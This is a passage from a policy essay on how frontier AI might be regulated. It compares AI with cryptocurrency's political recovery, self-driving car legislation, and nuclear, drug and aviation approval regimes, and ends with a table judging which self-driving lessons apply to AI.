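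Cryptocurrency is a closer precedent for AI's political spending. In November 2022 the exchange FTX collapsed, and its customers lost access to billions of dollars. Cryptocurrency companies still became the largest corporate donors of the 2024 elections, and in July 2025 the industry got the GENIUS Act, a federal law that gave legal standing to stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value) and required their issuers to keep reserves. Donald Trump had also embraced the industry, so the money may not have been decisive. AI donors copied the method in 2026 with much less success, probably in part because more voters had strong feelings about data centres than about digital tokens. Cryptocurrency's recovery shows that an industry can regain political favour within three years of a scandal. AI developers might find that harder after an accident that hurt the general public, because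 cryptocurrency's losses fell mainly on people who had chosen to buy it.

### Cars, reactors or medicines?

The case for using the self-driving record as a guide is that it involves the same legislatures, the same dispute over federal power and, in Google, one of the same companies. It also shows how badly people can misjudge a technology's dangers in advance. In *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, Lee (2024) recalls a 2016 survey about whether it is acceptable for a self-driving car to swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle. A law based on that dilemma would not have helped officials later, when they had to deal with software that kept reclassifying a pedestrian and a company that left facts out of its reports.

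Others prefer the example of industries in which officials review a company's work before the public is at risk. Kwon and Casper note that federal inspectors work on site at nuclear facilities and can see monitoring data in real time. Drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing. Federal regulators must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry airline passengers.

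Requiring approval in advance has problems too. A drug company tests a medicine for a particular condition, whereas nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Winter and Bullock oppose drug-style licensing that would allow only systems already proven safe. They say heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because it made a cleaner source of energy too expensive. But they accept that nobody would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons unregulated, and they expect transformative AI to have military uses. Approval in advance doesn't keep out industry influence either. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its work on the 737 MAX to Boeing before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

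The self-driving record is a better guide to how companies bargain with legislators than nuclear plants or drug trials, but those are more useful for working out what an inspector needs to see, because a frontier model can be dangerous before its release. Legislators could adopt similar inspections without also requiring licenses, since they can give inspectors access to a company without banning everything it can't prove safe.

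| Lesson from self-driving vehicles | Does it apply to frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have most influence over definitions and thresholds | Yes | Officials depend even more on what developers tell them |
| A company may present a commercial advantage as a safety rule | Yes | The same happened with electricity, and exemptions and duties can reveal it |
| Federal law may remove state rules before it supplies its own | Yes | The 2025 moratorium would have done so |
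| Established companies try to keep newcomers out | In part | The leading developers are newcomers themselves, and the groups they threaten are scattered |
| Rivals expose the flaws in each other's proposals | In part | Developers disagree about some rules, but few other well-funded companies oppose them |
| A permit lets officials stop an unsafe company quickly | In part | It would have to cover internal use, and nobody can recall published weights |
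| States compete for tests by loosening their rules | In part | Moving doesn't help a company avoid a law on sales, but might help it avoid one on internal work |
| Officials can pass a modest law and correct it after accidents | Only for smaller harms | The worst accident may be irreversible, and quiet years are weak evidence of safety |
| Crash rates can show whether the technology is safe | No | AI has no equivalent of crashes per mile for catastrophic risks |
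| An agency can take years to write detailed rules | No | Several generations of models may appear before it finishes |
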